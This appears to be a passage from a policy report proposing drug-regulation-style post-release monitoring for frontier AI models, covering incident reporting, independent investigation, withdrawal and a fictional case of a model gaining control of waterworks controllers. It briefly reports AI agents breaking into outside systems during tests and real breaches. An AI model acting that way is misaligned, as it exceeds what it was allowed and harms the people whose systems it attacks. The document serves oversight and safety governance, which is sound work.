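European companies must run a risk management system for each new medicine, check whether their precautions work and look for changes in the risks. In the United States, the FDA can require a similar plan to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. This duty applies easily to AI, and the Model Reports under the European code already come close to meeting it. A good plan would also list in advance the discoveries that would make the safeguards inadequate. For example, if a developer releases a model partly because it fails a certain hacking test, the plan should include the test and the score that would change the decision.

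The FDA can also order follow-up studies, either at approval or later (FDA, *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*). Most companies met their obligations in fiscal year 2024 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*).

A duty to test a released product when a regulator orders it may work better for AI than for drugs. If someone publishes a new elicitation method, a regulator could order the developer to try it on a released model and get results within weeks, while a drug study can take years. But the regulator would need staff who know which methods to ask for, and the developer would need to have kept the released version.

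Under the directive, each company must always have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance who lives in the EU and whose name and contact details the authorities know. Britain has a similar rule, but *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance* allows the person to live in the UK or the European Economic Area.

AI law could adopt this rule almost unchanged, making a specific person responsible for noticing new abilities. That person would need access to internal test results and the power to order a retest, since otherwise they could do little more than receive complaints.

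### Changing the label, restricting the model or withdrawing it

When the FDA tells a company to change a drug's label because of a new risk, the company has 30 days to submit a new label or a rebuttal. If it doesn't answer, the FDA can order the change, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. A Federal Register notice estimates that 36 companies a year will send a rebuttal. It also says that companies should post a new label on their websites within 10 days of approval.

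A regulator could use the same procedure for a model's system card. The right to a rebuttal matters because a reported ability may be a false alarm, as when small models flagged code as flawed even though programmers had already fixed it.

If a medicine seems dangerous enough, a European government can suspend it immediately and must tell the other governments why by the next working day. An expert committee then has up to 60 days to recommend anything from no action to permanent withdrawal. The European Medicines Agency also checks whether the concern applies to similar medicines. An AI regulator should likewise check whether a concern about one model applies to rival models, since they often have similar abilities.

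A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it much faster than a company can recall a drug, and it also has milder options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, describe five kinds of response:

- blocking certain users or groups
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering its answers
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down

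In one scenario, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour. Agent software that used to stop after a few minutes becomes useful, and journalists discover that people are using it to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, except for approved customers such as emergency services, and identifies the people responsible. The higher limit had made an enhancement-dependent ability practical without any change to the model's parameters.

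Customers may come to rely on an ability that the developer later has to restrict. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that contracts should allow for restrictions and that developers should help customers prepare backup systems. They also warn that a company that withdraws a model early may lose business to less careful competitors. That risk is a good argument for making some responses compulsory.

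*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed the basic principle that developers should repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards whenever important information about a model's capabilities emerges after release.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief responds to the recent break-ins by AI agents. According to the brief, voluntary investigations of some of them, including the Hugging Face breach, produced concrete lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions. The table lists the brief's recommendations and why they would help with latent capabilities.

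| Recommendation | Why it would help |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A blocked attack can reveal the same ability as a successful one |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | A developer may avoid awkward questions about its own model |
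| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | If the victim can't tell which model was involved, its developer may never hear of the attack |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic could search again for a break-in it had missed because it still had the transcripts |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to say little |
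| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons | Other companies' models may have the same ability |

Drug and device law has precedents for several of these. US drug companies must keep records of adverse reactions, including raw data, for ten years. Medical device makers must report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Of the 943 reports about AI devices that Babic and colleagues studied, 857 were classed as malfunctions, so a rule covering only deaths and injuries would have produced 86 reports.

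A safe harbour protects people who report from some of the legal consequences. US drug law has a mild version, under which a report is not an admission that the drug caused the reaction. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* goes further and proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. However, a careless company might report its mistake to avoid paying for it. A law could reduce this risk by preventing courts from using the report as evidence, while still letting victims sue over what the company did.

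### The California Report's reporting system

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends requiring developers to report harms and letting users report them voluntarily. The state would begin with a short, precise list of harms and revise it as reports came in. It would pass reports to agencies that know the field, which could often act under existing laws.

According to the report, this system should cost less than many other kinds of regulation, because companies would have to report only when an incident occurred. It could still be expensive. The report cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on compulsory incident reports, though it also states that the benefits are probably far greater.

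One of its suggestions is that a developer could be exempt from compulsory reporting if it did enough testing before release and published a summary. This would be a mistake for latent capabilities, because even a thoroughly tested model can have them and so still needs a reporting rule.

The report also calls for a separate safe harbour for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one in a 2024 open letter. Protecting outside researchers could matter as much as protecting developers, since those who fear losing an account or being sued may not disclose what they find.

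### Should an ability trigger a report before it does harm?

Companies can recognise a death or a break-in more easily than a dangerous ability, and almost any ability could do harm in the wrong hands. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions would make serious reports harder to spot, and that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are members of the forum and would have to comply with any broader rule.

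However, the forum's own work suggests that companies can define dangerous abilities well enough to report them to a regulator. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information with each other about "capabilities of concern", such as those related to biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The law would need a separate trigger for abilities, because adding near misses to the rules would not be enough. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. If a researcher shows on an isolated computer that a model can attack a power station, the experiment itself endangers nobody, so it is not a near miss.

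A reasonable trigger would require that someone has demonstrated the ability and recorded how they did it, that the developer had not already established that the model had it, and that it would change a decision about the model's release or safeguards. The risk management plan would make the last condition easier to check, because the developer would already have said which results would change its decision.

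The forum also worries that companies will share less if sharing can create a duty to report. The law could avoid this by starting the deadline when a company learns of the ability, whether or not it tells anyone else, so that the company would gain nothing by staying silent.

### Who should investigate?

The developer can start investigating at once because it has the model, the logs and the people who know how to use them. Drug law likewise makes the company investigate first. But the developer also has an incentive to conclude that the ability is minor or that the result came mostly from the user.

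An independent team should therefore repeat the most serious investigations, with access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. In the United States, for example, NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports on behalf of the regulator. Developers might likewise be more open with an investigator that can't fine them.

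Developers could pay for these investigations without choosing the investigators. European drug regulators are allowed to charge companies for monitoring medicines, but the regulators must control the money so that they stay independent.

### What should the public learn?

Medical regulation tends towards openness. European authorities publish their assessments and summaries of companies' risk plans, and they can reveal commercial secrets if public health requires it. Publishing this information lets outsiders check the regulators' work and warns people who would otherwise take the risk unknowingly.

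If an AI ability is dangerous, the same openness could help attackers. The California Report suggests keeping reports confidential where necessary and letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers. But a regulator that could keep everything secret might hide its own mistakes.

A time limit would help. The regulator could publish a general description after 90 days, unless it gave a written reason for waiting, and keep the prompts and tools confidential for longer. Under European drug law, authorities normally give each other at least 24 hours' notice before announcing a safety concern. An AI regulator could similarly warn companies whose products the model can attack, but give them more time.

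### How to avoid a flood of trivial reports

If developers had to report every unexpected capability to the regulator, its staff would spend their time reading about harmless ones. Drug companies put less urgent cases in periodic reports, which avoids some of this problem, and AI developers could do the same.

Suppose a developer receives 20,000 user reports in a quarter. Of these, 1,000 describe abilities that are not on its published list, and staff can reproduce 100. Four of those 100 would change a decision about safeguards. The developer would send the regulator four urgent reports and list the other 96 abilities in its quarterly report.

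This lets the developer decide what matters, so the regulator should check a sample of the 19,900 reports that the developer left out. If it reads 200 at random and finds no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.5% by the rule of three, which still allows for about 300 wrongly rejected reports. The regulator should therefore look more closely at the 900 unlisted abilities that staff failed to reproduce, where mistakes are more likely.

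### Open-weight developers and small firms

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because nobody can enforce restrictions on copies that people have already downloaded. But the developer can still accept reports, retest the original file, correct the system card and warn people at risk, so the enforcement problem doesn't justify giving such models few duties after release. It could also be a reason not to release the most capable models this way at all.

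Companies that distribute or run the models could do some of the monitoring. The California Report suggests they publish figures on downloads, queries and users. They could also pass on reports of new abilities within five days, as drug distributors do, and stop offering a version that proves too dangerous. None of this would affect private copies, so developers of open-weight models should do more elicitation and fine-tuning tests before release.

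Small firms might struggle to pay for a monitoring team, and heavy duties could leave the market to a few large companies. But a dangerous ability is just as dangerous in a small company's model. Drug law suggests a compromise. In Europe, makers of generic medicines must report serious reactions but usually don't have to send periodic reports, because regulators already know the active substance.

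A small firm that builds on another company's model could forward reports and leave the retesting to the original developer. A firm that trains its own model would have to report dangerous abilities whatever its size, but would have to file quarterly reports only if many people used the model or the model passed certain capability tests.

### Is AI too general and too changeable?

Critics of a drug-style system can point out that a medicine has a fixed composition and a stated purpose. Solaiman (2025) explains in *From Bench to Bedside* that medical device rules have typically covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm can change as it processes new data, so it may behave differently from the version the regulator approved.

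AI's generality also means that any fixed list of failure categories would soon be out of date. The AI Incident Database contrasts AI with aviation and gives examples of AI failures that have little in common, such as a camera that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate and deepfakes that fooled a bank's identity checks. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's idea of a "malfunction" doesn't fit many problems with medical AI, such as a system that works poorly for one group of patients.

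These are good arguments against relying on a single approval, but they make monitoring after release more important. Because algorithms can change, Solaiman proposes oversight throughout a system's life, from research to everyday use. Many general-purpose models also change less than the critics suggest, because their parameters stay fixed until the developer releases an update. An investigator can retest the same version, even though its answers vary. Short deadlines and free-text reports would address much of what remains of the critics' objections.

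Fields other than drug regulation could also serve as models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and life sciences research that others could misuse. Such research is the closest match for a latent capability, because the worry starts with what someone could do with a discovery.

The critics are right that regulators can't weigh an AI model's benefits against its harms as they do a drug's. Doctors prescribe a drug for particular illnesses, but a model may write software, translate letters and teach algebra, and nobody can total those benefits and compare them with one dangerous ability. Regulators should usually restrict the dangerous use and withdraw the model only when restrictions fail.

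### A fictional case, day by day

The developer of an imaginary model, Tern 4, hears six months after release that the model can take control of a valve controller used in small waterworks. The model failed all 50 attempts at this task before release. In its risk plan, the developer committed to reconsidering its safeguards if the model ever succeeded.

The timeline assumes a law with the duties proposed above. It keeps the 15-day limit for a full report and adds a short notice within two days of confirming an ability that could endanger many people.

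| Day | What happens | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher sends a transcript of Tern 4 taking over a test controller, using newly published agent software. The responsible person tells staff to keep the logs and the exact version. | Named person, data preservation |
| 1 | Staff repeat the requests and succeed in 2 of 5 attempts. The developer blocks this kind of task for most customers and privately warns the controller's manufacturer. | Temporary restriction, private warning |
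| 3 | In new tests, Tern 4 succeeds in 0 of 50 attempts with the original method and 21 of 50 with the new software. | Confirmation |
| 5 | The developer sends the regulator a one-page notice with the results and no theory about the cause. | Two-day notice |
| 8 | A log search finds three accounts that tried the same thing. Two belong to security firms. The developer closes the third and finds no sign of a real attack. | Active surveillance |
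| 12 | At the regulator's request, rivals run the same test. One of their models succeeds in 15 of 50 attempts, and its developer also restricts it. | Check of similar products |
| 15 | The developer sends a full report with its methods, usage figures and responses. | Urgent report |
| 30 | Independent evaluators reproduce the result and fail to get around the block. The manufacturer releases a repair. | Independent investigation |
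| 45 | The developer corrects the system card. The regulator keeps the restriction in place while waterworks install the repair. | Label change |
| 90 | Tern 4 fails all 50 attempts on repaired controllers. The regulator publishes a general description and lets the developer relax the block for approved security firms. | Public notice |
| 180 | The developer repeats the test with the best new software and reports the result. | Required follow-up study |

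The day 3 results show that the ability depends on the new software. With 21 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate is probably between 28% and 56%. The day 90 test had no successes, but by the exact formula for zero events, the true rate could still be almost 6%, so the block stays in place for everyone else and the regulator orders another test.

If the evaluators had got around the block easily and the manufacturer had needed a year to repair the controller, the regulator should have suspended Tern 4. Hospitals and other customers could have moved to an older model that had not shown the capability in the same test.

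If Tern 4 had been an open-weight model, neither a block nor a suspension would have affected copies already in use. The developer and the hosting companies could have stopped offering it, but the waterworks' safety would have depended mainly on the private warning and how quickly they installed the repair.
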